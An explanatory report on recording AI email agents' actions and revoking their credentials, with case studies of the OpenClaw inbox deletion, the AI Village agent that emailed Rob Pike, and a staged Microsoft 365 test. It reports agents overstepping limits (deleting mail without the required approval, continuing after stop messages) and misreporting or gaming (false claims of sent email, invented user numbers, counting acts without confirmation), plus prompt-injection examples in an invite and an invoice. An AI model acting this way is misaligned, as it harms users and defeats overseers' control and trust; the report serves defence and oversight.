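# Auditing an AI agent's email actions and revoking its access quickly

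## How an AI agent reaches a mailbox, and what recording and revoking its access involve

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out on other systems. Email agents search inboxes, summarise threads, draft and send replies, and file or delete messages. Auditing such an agent means keeping records that let an investigator later reconstruct each thing it did to a mailbox, at whose request and with which credential. Revoking its access means invalidating that credential or permission before it would have expired, so that the email service rejects the agent's next request.

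Recording an agent's actions and revoking its access are connected, because an administrator who cannot tell which program emptied a folder does not know which credential to cancel. Both are harder for an agent than for an ordinary mail program. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a separation of roles in their review of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The component that chooses an action, the person who asked for the work, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different parties.

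### The path of one email

Suppose Maria, who works in accounts, asks her AI agent to reply to a supplier's latest message and say that the payment goes out on Friday. The agent's software gives the model her request along with a list of tools the model can call. The email service has received nothing yet, so only the agent trace can contain her request. This trace is the record that the agent's software keeps of its instructions, model outputs and tool calls.

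The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case, the call is a search for the supplier's name. The model has no direct connection to the mailbox, so the software around it runs the search and returns the results. On a second call, the software fetches the text of the message. The agent trace can record both calls and their results. The provider log, which is the email or identity service's own record of actions on a mailbox and the credentials used for them, can record a search and a read.

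A third call asks to send an email and gives the recipient, subject and body. The agent's software passes the call to a tool server, a program between the agent and the email service that carries out the agent's requests. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting agents to tools. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) judged MCP to be leading in adoption. The tool server can log which client called it, when, and with what arguments. It then builds a request in the form the email service expects, attaches a credential and sends it.

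The tool server handles both halves of this exchange, so it is a good place to attach a correlation identifier, a value that appears in several logs and lets an investigator join the entries about one action. Without one, the investigator has to match entries by time and recipient, which works for an isolated email but much less well for an agent making hundreds of calls an hour.

The email service checks the credential, saves a copy of the message in the sent folder and sends it to the supplier's mail server. The service's log can record the mailbox, the action, the time and the credential. The supplier's server also makes a record, but Maria's employer has no control over that record or the delivered message.

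No single record on this path is enough. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off among the points where an organisation might block a call: controls close to the model have more context but less power to enforce a decision than controls close to the mailbox. Logging involves a similar trade-off. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service would find a valid credential and an external recipient, just as it would for a message the user wanted. The agent trace contains the explanation for the call, but the software under investigation wrote that trace. Investigators would therefore prefer a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect later changes to its entries.

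### OAuth: access without the password

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with giving a program the mailbox password, which is the obvious way to let it in. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form, and it gets far more access than it needs. Anyone who breaks into the program also gets the password. The worst problem for revocation is that the owner cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them.

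OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with credentials made for one program. Maria's agent sends her browser to an authorization server, which her email provider typically runs. She signs in there and sees a consent screen listing the scopes the agent requests, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. If she approves, the server sends a one-time code back through her browser, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived credential that it presents with each request to the mailbox. The software usually also gets a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets it obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, without asking Maria again. An agent she approved in March may therefore still be reading her mail in October.

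Under Hardt's standard, refresh tokens go only to the authorization server, never to the mailbox service. Cancelling one stops the agent from getting new access tokens but does not by itself disable an access token it already holds. That access token may be an identifier that the service looks up, in which case deleting the entry disables the token at the next lookup. It may instead carry its own permissions under a digital signature. The mailbox service can then verify it without contacting another system, and the signature remains valid after an administrator cancels the grant. The standard does not cover communication between the authorization server and the mailbox service, so each provider decides how a cancellation reaches the mailbox and how quickly.

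Scopes limit the damage an agent can do, but only roughly. Google offers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings. Another, `gmail.modify`, allows reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The `gmail.compose` scope covers both managing drafts and sending, so an organisation that wants an agent to draft but never send has to enforce that limit elsewhere, for instance in the tool server. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sending scope also does not limit who receives the mail or what it is about.

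When an agent reaches a mailbox through a tool server, the agent presents one token to the tool server, and the tool server presents another to the email service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server from forwarding the agent's token. One reason, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that the email service's logs may then attribute the request to a different source and identity from the tool server that sent it.

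The specification does not cover how the tool server should log in to the email service. South found that this step often relied on custom code. According to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026), the operator can supply an API key through an environment variable, a setting that the tool server reads from the machine it runs on. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization between the agent and the tool server is optional, and tool servers that run locally and exchange data directly with the agent's software are supposed to take their credentials from the environment. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) cites an open request on the project's repository for a standard way to pass the user's identity from the tool server to the service behind it, and reports that every enterprise integration currently uses an improvised solution.

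Revoking the agent's token for the tool server does not revoke the tool server's own token for the mailbox. Anyone who steals that second token can keep using it, and their requests will look legitimate to the email service.

### Whose identity the email service receives

With on-behalf-of access, an agent acts with a user's delegated permission. In Microsoft's version, the user signs in and consents, and the agent then exchanges the resulting token for one that the downstream service accepts. The token should identify both parties, and Microsoft's agent tokens do this with one field for the agent that made the request and another for the subject whose access it uses. However, South reported that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues,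 only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

With app-only access, no user signs in. The agent authenticates as itself, and an administrator assigns its permissions directly. This suits a job that runs overnight on a shared support inbox. The log then records which agent acted, but not which person, if any, wanted the action. Microsoft also supports an arrangement in between, in which the agent has its own user account and perhaps its own mailbox, so its correspondence stays separate from any employee's.

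An API key is a fixed secret that proves only that the sender has it. Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised copy of it, and they rate revocation of such keys as manual and irregular.

Some agents don't use an API and instead operate a web browser in which the user is already signed in to webmail. South warns that these agents bypass every control built on API authorization. There is no consent screen and no scopes limit the agent, so it can do whatever the user can do on the page. To the email service, the agent's actions look like the user's own.

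| Access | Identity the service receives | What it takes to cut off |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of | The user, and the agent if the token names it | Cancelling that user's grant to that agent |
| App-only | The agent | Disabling the agent's identity, for every mailbox it reaches |
| API key | Whoever holds the key | Deleting the key, along with the access of any other program that shares it |
| Signed-in browser session | The user | Ending the user's session, which signs out the user as well |

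### The actions an audit must cover

Seven kinds of mailbox action need a record. The table uses Microsoft 365 event names. Most of them appear in Tenable's *6.1.2 (L1) Ensure mailbox audit actions are configured*, a configuration check that also sets the log to keep entries for 180 days.

| Action | Why it matters | Microsoft 365 event |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Discloses content and brings outside text into the model's input | MailItemsAccessed |
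| Searching | Reveals what the agent, or a thief, was after | SearchQueryInitiated |
| Drafting | Puts words in the owner's name, one step from sending | Create |
| Sending | Reaches other people and may commit the owner to something | Send, SendAs, SendOnBehalf |
| Deleting | Destroys mail, possibly including evidence | MoveToDeletedItems, SoftDelete, HardDelete |
| Forwarding | Gives existing mail to a new reader | Send, or a rule change if automatic |
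| Changing rules | Moves, deletes or forwards mail that has not arrived yet | UpdateInboxRules |

Microsoft turns mailbox auditing on by default and records a preset list of actions for each of three sign-in types (owner, delegate and administrator). There is no separate type for agents, so an investigator has to work out from the credential whether a program was involved. Searches are the least well recorded. Tenable's check omits the search event from its owner and delegate lists, and Fortinet describes the event as a person searching in Outlook or the Windows 10 Mail app. By that description, an agent that searches through an API may leave no search event.

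An agent's reads need to be logged as carefully as its sends. Google's *Restricted Scopes*, which lists the permissions Google classes as "restricted", includes the scopes for reading messages and even for viewing only their headers and labels, but not the scope that permits only sending. A mailbox holds contracts, medical letters and password-reset links, and revoking a token does not undo their disclosure. After a theft, whom the organisation must notify usually depends on what the thief read.

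Another reason to record what an agent reads is that hostile instructions get in through reading. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment or for data to be sent elsewhere, a second agent receives the job without the read-only limit, and the email or payment service accepts a valid credential. With the read record, an investigator can identify the message that caused the final action, which would otherwise look like an authorised agent doing something inexplicable.

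Records of email reads are incomplete. Microsoft combines read events into fewer entries to reduce the volume. Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)* warns that when a mailbox is throttled, meaning that heavy activity is limited, the service stops recording some reads but still records other actions. It advises investigators to assume that unrecorded reads took place. An agent working through years of correspondence seems more likely to reach that limit than a person opening messages one at a time.

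### Four acts that people call "stopping" an agent

Someone who says "I stopped it" may mean any of four things, and they differ in what they leave running.

**Telling the agent to stop** adds a sentence to the model's input but leaves every credential valid. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforcement point, because the model follows it only with some probability and no independent control stops the agent if the model doesn't comply.

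**Ending the agent's process** stops that copy from making more tool calls but does not revoke its tokens. A scheduler may restart the agent, another copy may be running elsewhere, and the tool server may still be working through requests it has already accepted. Someone with a stolen token can also use it without the process.

An administrator can block new tokens at the authorization server by revoking the refresh token or disabling the agent's identity. The agent can then no longer renew its access, but its current access token may keep working until it expires, after a lifetime set by the provider.

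**Invalidating existing tokens** makes the email service refuse tokens that haven't expired. Of the four, only this one ends access immediately, and only if the service checks whether a token has been cancelled, as well as whether it has expired and has a valid signature.

South argues that cancelling current credentials is not enough when an agent's identity may be compromised. The organisation should also delete the identity and propagate the deletion to every connected system, so that nothing can issue it fresh credentials. Surapani and colleagues want separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and the audit records survive. The sensible order is to suspend the identity everywhere, export the logs, and then delete the identity, which addresses both South's concern about leftover access and Surapani and colleagues' concern about lost evidence.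 Neither approach stops work already under way, and Surapani and colleagues list the revocation of sub-agents, cached data and pending calls as unresolved.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an agent's first unwanted action until the service refuses its requests. It has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for revocation to take effect

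Suppose an agent deletes a message every two seconds. Maria notices after ten minutes, her administrator needs five more to identify the credential and agree to cancel it, and the existing token works for another 45. The agent runs for an hour and deletes 1,800 messages. If the service refused the token within one minute of the cancellation order, the agent would run for 16 minutes and delete 480. Halving the time Maria takes to notice would instead save only 150 messages. If a thief reads mail quietly for ten days before anyone looks, nearly all of the access happens before detection, so faster revocation barely reduces the total.

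Detecting a problem requires records that arrive promptly and a person or program watching them. Deciding to revoke access is faster when the log names the agent and its credential, and when the administrator already knows what else will break. A key shared with the billing system, for example, can delay the decision. How quickly the revocation takes effect depends on the type of token and the provider's systems.

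Even after all of an agent's tokens have stopped working, the emails it sent remain sent and any forwarding rule it created stays active. The email service runs the rule itself, without the agent's tokens, so the rule keeps copying new mail to its destination until someone finds it in the log and removes it.

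## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an AI agent clear out her personal inbox while she messaged it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone. She described the incident on X, with screenshots. The software developer Willison (2026) copied her posts to his weblog on 23 February, with a transcription of the main screenshot.

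Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue, and PC Gamer acknowledged that it might not be real. A hoax seems unlikely, because the commands in her screenshot belong to a real Gmail tool and her stop messages failed as one would expect from OpenClaw's code at the time.

### From the test inbox to the real one

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", where it worked well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

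The screenshot shows the deletion already under way. The agent posted commands to the chat as it ran them, with comments inside them describing their purpose. One command was meant to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for a list of messages to keep, and another was meant to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later told the agent in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

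The screenshot doesn't show when the first deletion happened or when the agent was killed, so the exposure window was probably longer than three minutes, but outsiders can't tell how much longer. Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and decided to stop the agent by 6:01, then spent the rest of the time finding a control that worked.

### How the instruction disappeared

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every email an agent reads uses some of it. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw performs what it calls compaction: a model summarises the older part of the conversation, and the agent continues with the summary and the most recent messages. OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)*, documentation from about the time of the incident, gives the condition that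 triggers it:

tokens in use > context window − reserve

The default reserve was at least 20,000 tokens, and compaction kept roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word. With a window of 200,000 tokens, compaction would start at about 180,000 and summarise the earlier 160,000 or so. Yue gave her instruction before the agent began reading the inbox, so it would have been in the part the model summarised. A summary that kept the task (clear out old mail) but dropped the condition (wait for approval) would be enough to produce what she saw.

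By Yue's own account, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. This would also explain why the agent had worked well on the toy inbox in the weeks before. If that inbox never filled the context window, those weeks tested the agent only while the instruction was still in its context.

Yue was not certain, though. When another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive had caused the deletion, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When Yue questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, as LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports. This is weak evidence against compaction, because a model asked to explain itself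 produces a plausible explanation from the text it has, and by then that text included Yue's complaint that the agent had acted without her approval.

OpenClaw already had a partial safeguard. By default, it prompted the model to save notes to disk shortly before compaction, but this helped only if the model wrote down the right things. A user could also put a rule in the agent's memory file, where, according to Tom's Hardware, it would effectively survive compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* says that in newer versions the summary keeps a size-limited copy of the user's active request, even through repeated compactions. It also says that older details and pending requests may still drop out when the summary runs short of space. An approval rule that has to hold every time should be enforced somewhere compaction cannot affect, such as the scopes on the agent's credential.

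### Why the stop messages did not stop it

OpenClaw's software checks each chat message before the model receives it. If the message is a stop command, the software aborts the run regardless of what the model would have done. Yue's messages never triggered this. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the entire message previously had to be `/stop` or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". Capitalization didn't matter, so "STOP" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not because it contained an extra word. Another user pointed this out to Yue on X after the event.

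A message that fails the check goes to the model as ordinary input, and it may not arrive immediately. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a derived project's copy of OpenClaw's January documentation, says that by default the software held any message sent during a run and delivered it after the run ended. Yue has not said which setting she used. If it was the default, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting her mail. This could explain why the agent kept going, which press reports describe as ignoring her.

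In April, OpenClaw (2026) changed the default so that messages go into the active run. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, they take effect at the next "model boundary", meaning the next time the software calls the model. That is sooner, but perhaps not soon enough here, because a command that loops through an inbox is a single tool call, and the model may get no further input until the loop finishes. The model also has to comply with the message once it receives it.

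The project changed its stop commands within days of Yue's post. The first change added two of her exact phrases and made the check ignore trailing punctuation. It still left out "do not do that", and one of its automated tests confirmed that the phrase would not stop a run. In version 2026.2.24-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) added that phrase and stop words in other languages.

| Yue's message | Stopped a run before the change | Stops a run since version 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
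|---|---|---|
| 6:01, "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02, "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The software still compares the whole message with a list of stop commands, so it treats "stop deleting my emails" as ordinary input. A looser check might abort a run whenever a user asked the agent to stop a newsletter, but the strict one requires a frightened user to remember the right words, and those change. The list in OpenClaw's current documentation now includes "halt" and no longer includes "wait". According to the same documentation, users can stop background processes that the agent has started by asking it to run a kill command, which again relies on the model.

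Killing the processes on the Mac mini worked because the operating system can end a process without the program's cooperation, but Yue had to get to the machine to do it. Revoking the credential doesn't need the agent's cooperation either, because Google blocks the access, and it can be done remotely.

### The credential, and what Yue could have done from her phone

The commands in the screenshot start with `gog`, a command-line program for Google accounts that served as the tool server here. The instructions for its package, gogcli (2026), describe the usual setup. The user registers an OAuth client in their own Google Cloud project and approves its access. The program then stores the refresh token in the Mac's keychain, so that the user can "authenticate once, use indefinitely". It can also use service accounts, which are non-human Google identities, but only with Google Workspace, Google's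 service for organisations. Tom's Hardware describes Yue's inbox as personal, so she had almost certainly given the agent on-behalf-of access through a refresh token on the Mac mini.

By default the program asks for full access to Gmail, including permission to delete messages permanently without putting them in Trash. It also has a read-only option, under which Google rejects any attempt to change the mailbox. Users authorise each account separately, so Yue could have made this inbox read-only and still let the agent archive mail in the others. The agent needed only read access to suggest what to delete. If it had lost the instruction and tried to delete messages with read-only access, it would have received a series of error messages and the inbox would have stayed intact.

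She could also have revoked the access from her phone. Google lets account holders remove an app's access in their account settings, which open in a phone's browser. gog could not have renewed its access after that, although a token Google had already issued might have kept working for a time. Finding the right entry might have taken a while, because it would have carried whatever name Yue gave her OAuth client, which need not have been "OpenClaw" or "gog". The agent was also working on more than one account, and she would have had to open the settings of the right one. All this might have taken her as long as the run to the Mac mini. Sending the single word "stop" would have been the fastest thing to try.

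Revoking the agent's access lasts longer than killing its process, which leaves the refresh token in the keychain. After the kill, Yue talked with the agent about what it had done, so it was running again by then. Unless she had revoked its access in between, it could still delete her mail. Its memory file now had a "hard rule" to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. That rule should survive compaction better than a chat message, but it works only if the model follows it.

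### What survived, and what Gmail can restore

Yue's chat history survived on her phone, including many of the agent's commands. The Mac mini should have held a fuller record of what the agent did. According to OpenClaw's February documentation, the software records each session's messages, tool calls, tool results and compaction summaries in a transcript file. Compaction shortens what the model receives but leaves the earlier entries in the file, and killing the processes does not delete the file. The transcript could show whether the summary had kept Yue's instruction, and when the first and last deletions ran. Yue published screenshots but not the transcript, so outsiders cannot check either point. The agent could also have altered the transcript, which is an ordinary file rather than a tamper-evident log, because it could run commands on that computer.

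Reports disagree about how many emails were affected. The posts that Willison copied give no number. The agent's reply, quoted by LatestLY, put the total at "hundreds of emails", including both trashed and archived ones. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds were deleted. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives more than 200, and IBTimes UK says thousands vanished, but neither states a basis for its figure. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* describes the whole inbox as gone, while the AI Incident Database entry *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The best-supported figure is hundreds trashed or archived, in unknown proportions, but it comes from the agent's own description of what it did.

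The proportions matter because archived messages are easier to recover than deleted ones. Archiving a message in Gmail removes it from the inbox but keeps it in All Mail, and the user can move it back at any time. The user can restore a message from Trash for 30 days, after which Gmail deletes it permanently. The user cannot undo a permanent deletion, but in an organisation's Workspace account an administrator can recover the message for up to 25 more days.

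The comments in the agent's commands and its later reply both refer to trashing, so Yue could probably have restored everything within the 30 days. But the credential also allowed permanent deletion, and a comment in a command does not prove what the command did. A user can find out by checking Trash and All Mail before the 30 days run out.

Restoring an inbox exactly as it was is harder than recovering the messages. Trash contains both the agent's deletions and the owner's. All Mail is worse because it does not show when a message was archived, so a message the agent archived that evening looks the same as one the owner archived years ago. The agent's transcript, which includes its searches and their results, is the best guide to which messages to move back to the inbox.

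## The AI Village email to Rob Pike, traced through the agent's own log

On Christmas Day 2025 an AI agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Pike posted a screenshot of it with a furious reply. The agent belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives AI models their own computers, a shared group chat and a series of goals. Outsiders know about the OpenClaw deletion mainly from Yue's screenshots, but the AI Village publishes its agents' traces on its website. The day after the agent emailed Pike, Willison (2025) used those traces to work out how the email came about, in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

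Willison couldn't easily find the incident in the site's replay pages. He saved all the data that one of those pages loaded, found Pike's name in it, and had a coding agent extract the relevant entries. The four entries he published span six minutes. Timestamps are a safer guide than day numbers for retracing his steps, because his link is to Day 265 of the experiment and Christmas is Day 268 in the log.

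### From a goal to a recipient

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on the project's own site, reproduces the message in which a human operator gave the ten agents their goal on 22 December. Without mentioning email, the operator asked them to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to make them "as wonderful" as they could. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that it was appreciated.

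According to the same page, the agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, an agent named after the Anthropic model it runs on, took on emailing thanks to open-source maintainers. It sent the first email at 19:22 UTC that day. By Christmas it had moved on to famous programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, then to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and then to Pike, whom it described in the log as "a legendary figure".

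Opus found Pike's address on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Adding `.patch` to the web address of a saved code change displays the author's email address, even if their profile hides it. Opus had discovered this the day before, and it used the trick on a change to the Go programming language.

### Six minutes in Gmail

The agent worked in short computer sessions and posted a report after each one.

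| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | Found the address and typed it in the "To" field. No subject or body yet. |
| 18:39:29 | Confirmed the address and typed the subject. Body still missing. |
| 18:42:26 | Typed a six-paragraph body but had not checked it on screen. Send not clicked, 58 messages in the Sent folder. |
| 18:43:34 | Clicked Send and saw the "Message sent" notice. 59 messages in the Sent folder. |

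The checks in the last row were "Law M", the agents' routine for proving that an email had gone out. Opus then marked Pike as complete and started considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for its next email. Another agent had already emailed Eich and Torvalds on Christmas Eve.

### What the operators changed

At about 18:00 UTC on 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and the operators added the rule to the agents' prompt. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later Binksmith banned unsolicited code submissions and comments on GitHub too. In a reply to Willison, he conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when agents were emailing organisations while working on an earlier goal about poverty.

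Almost four days passed between Opus's first thank-you email and the ban. The agents ran for only about four hours a day, which limited the number of emails. The operators stopped the emails with an instruction but left the agents' access to Gmail in place, so the exposure window never strictly closed. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the project's page on the agent, shows the same email address in the agent's memory in December 2026.

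The operators later added an approval step. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent that wants to contact a person must first submit the recipient and the content, and the operators approve the request if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. After a refusal, the agent gets a prompt not to go ahead, but Binksmith describes no technical block, so the agent could presumably ignore the refusal and click Send. Operators can still use the requests as an audit record, comparing them with the Sent folder to find any message that went out without approval.

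### What the trace adds to a provider log

A provider log for this mailbox could have shown that the agent's account sent a message to Pike at 18:43 UTC, but not the goal, which is needed to see the agent's mistake. The operator had asked for confirmation that the recipient appreciated the act, but the agent declared the act complete after checking only that the message had been sent. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness, with only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. The ban on unsolicited email addressed only the emails. An operator who had read the agent's own log on the first evening could also have corrected how the agents counted completed acts.

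The trace also records where the address came from, which a recipient may well want to know and a provider log would not normally include. It lists the people the agent was considering next, so an operator watching it live could have stepped in before the fourth email.

The log is less informative about why the agent chose Pike over anyone else. In the four entries, the agent gives his achievements as the reason for writing to him but doesn't compare him with other candidates. It also doesn't consider whether he would want the email, or whether to send one at all.

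### A stated reason may not be the cause

Something other than Pike's achievements may have led the agent to email him. It had just written to two other language designers, it had a way to find the email addresses of people who publish code, and its goal rewarded volume. Any of these could have mattered as much as the reason it gave, which is itself text the model generated.

The project's own reviews give reason for caution about relying on an agent's recorded reasoning. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports a search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception, which found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. In other cases, agents made false claims that served their goals, with no sign of intent in their reasoning. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an agent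 that invented user numbers for a puzzle game it was promoting by email in November. In its reasoning, the agent described the numbers only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That may well be why it included them, but an auditor reading the reasoning would not learn that they were false.

A trace covers a single run, so it can't establish what caused the agent to choose Pike. That would require running the agent again with one thing changed, such as removing the words "as many" from the goal, and repeating this enough times to see a difference. Tekofsky makes a similar point about the whole project, calling its events existence proofs and warning against generalising from them.

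The exact prompts would also help, but the public data omits them. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which describes the full export, says the operators may release them separately to vetted researchers. The agents' standing prompt includes a reminder of the current goal, so Opus was less likely than Yue's agent to lose its instructions when its memory was condensed. Only the prompt would show whether that reminder included the condition about appreciation.

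### Reports, screenshots and delivery

The agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots. The screenshots are a good check because the AI Village's server takes one after each action, whatever the model writes about it. The export contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, with the action taken, the model's messages and a reference to the screenshot. But the export comes from the operators' own database, so it is only as trustworthy as their safeguards against later changes.

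False reports of sent email are a known problem in the AI Village. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported sending outreach emails for its online shop, and a fan pointed out that it hadn't. Opus 4.5 had a habit of typing an email and ending the session without clicking Send. The agents also confuse themselves with each other. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcing that it would answer a reader's question on its blog. Sonnet discovered that the question was on Opus 4.5's blog only when it looked for the comment. An investigator should therefore use the account and session records to establish which agent acted, and give little weight to an agent's use of "I".

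Summaries of the log add further errors. AI Digest's account of the week, which was written by a language model and warns of possible inaccuracies, puts complaints from van Rossum and another developer, Dan Abramov, at 18:10 on 25 December. Van Rossum can't have complained then, because the log shows the email to him went out at 10:28 AM Pacific time (18:28 UTC). The wrong time makes it look as though Opus emailed Pike half an hour after van Rossum told it to stop. The agents probably read the complaints on 26 December, since the same account quotes an agent saying that they supported "Adam's new policy", which dates from that day.

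An accurate report that a message was sent does not establish that it arrived. The "Message sent" notice and the higher count in the Sent folder show that Gmail accepted the message. Both would normally appear even if the address didn't exist, and a failure notice would follow later. In two weeks that autumn, the AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Tekofsky's article originally had "sent" for these emails, as Willison's quotation shows, but now has "attempted to send".

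The agent considered Pike's address verified because it appeared in a code change, which proves only that he had used it at some point. The evidence of delivery is Pike's own screenshot, which shows the same subject line and a time of 5:43 AM. That is 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's in December, so the message arrived within about a minute of the agent's click. It was already 26 December there, although Hawking writes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Pike woke up to it on Christmas Day.

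### Why Gmail would see an ordinary user

Opus sent the email through a browser. Willison states that the agents use the regular Gmail interface, which is consistent with the "To" field, Send button and pop-up notice in the log. The agent typed the body with xdotool, a program that simulates a keyboard and mouse. In the general setup Binksmith describes, the model picks an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, the server carries it out on the agent's computer, and the model receives a new screenshot. One agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, can't process images and uses Gmail through a script instead.

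When an agent uses Gmail through a signed-in browser, there is no OAuth client to log, so the provider's log may show only a user session. Here the account name identified the agent, because each agent in the AI Village has its own Google Workspace account. Separate accounts also keep the provider's records of each agent distinct when the agents confuse one another.

If an agent had been working in Maria's browser, its emails and hers would have come from the same account and possibly the same session. Her employer would need the agent trace to tell them apart. If the agent ran on a different computer, the network address could help. Outsiders can't compare network addresses for the AI Village because the public export removes those of the agents' servers.

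An email sent under a model's name can also lead people to blame the wrong organisation, because the name doesn't identify who operates the agent. Pike's message was from "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. The operator could be identified from the sender's domain and the signature, which both named the AI Village.

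### Cutting off an agent that uses a browser

Opus used Gmail through a browser session, so an administrator who wanted to shut it out would have no app token to revoke. The administrator would have to change the account's password and any other sign-in credentials, and end every open session. Ending the sessions alone wouldn't be enough if the agent could sign in again. AI Digest had to remove passwords from the commands and outputs in its export, so some of the agents probably could. An agent may also have saved a password it handled in its memory, and the administrator would have to keep the new password out of its reach.

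Suspending the whole account is simpler, and it locks nobody else out when each agent has its own account. DeepSeek's script would need a separate check, since ending browser sessions may not affect whatever credential it uses.

None of this necessarily covers the other services an agent has joined. The AI Village's agents can sign in to other websites with their Google accounts, and some have joined Substack and Twitter that way. Those sites may keep an agent signed in after its Google session ends. Willison at first thought the operators should have disabled the Workspace accounts instead of relying on a prompt, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for a free webmail account and keep sending email. To prevent that, the operators would have to restrict which sites the agent's computer can reach, or switch the computer off.

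## A test email in Microsoft 365, reconstructed from three logs

On 8 May 2026, an agent account in Microsoft 365 sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address, `bigwig_CFO@importantcompany.com`. The agent had on-behalf-of access to the mailbox of a user called Matt. The evidence for this case comes entirely from provider logs, whereas the best evidence about the OpenClaw and AI Village agents came from the agents' own software. Graeber published the log entries almost in full in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

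Graeber, who writes for the security company Red Canary, staged the email. The sign-in log gives the user's full name as Matt Graeber, and the agent came from a template named "Dev Agent Identity Blueprint - NOT FOR PROD". The email is the last of three scenarios in his series. For the second, a suspicious message in Microsoft Teams, he published the script he had written to send it, which is in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. The email's log entries also list PowerShell as the sending software, so a language model probably wasn't involved. The logs show that someone or something used an agent's identity, but a model's own decision, a script or a thief with the agent's credential could all leave the same entries.

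Some vendors have reported the test as a real attack. Aviatrix describes an attacker who exploited on-behalf-of access, and estimates a day of downtime and a loss of $5,000. Graeber's post is the only account of the email among its listed sources. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Logs Expose Risky Assistive Agent Activity* likewise calls the email "a specific incident".

### From consent to sending

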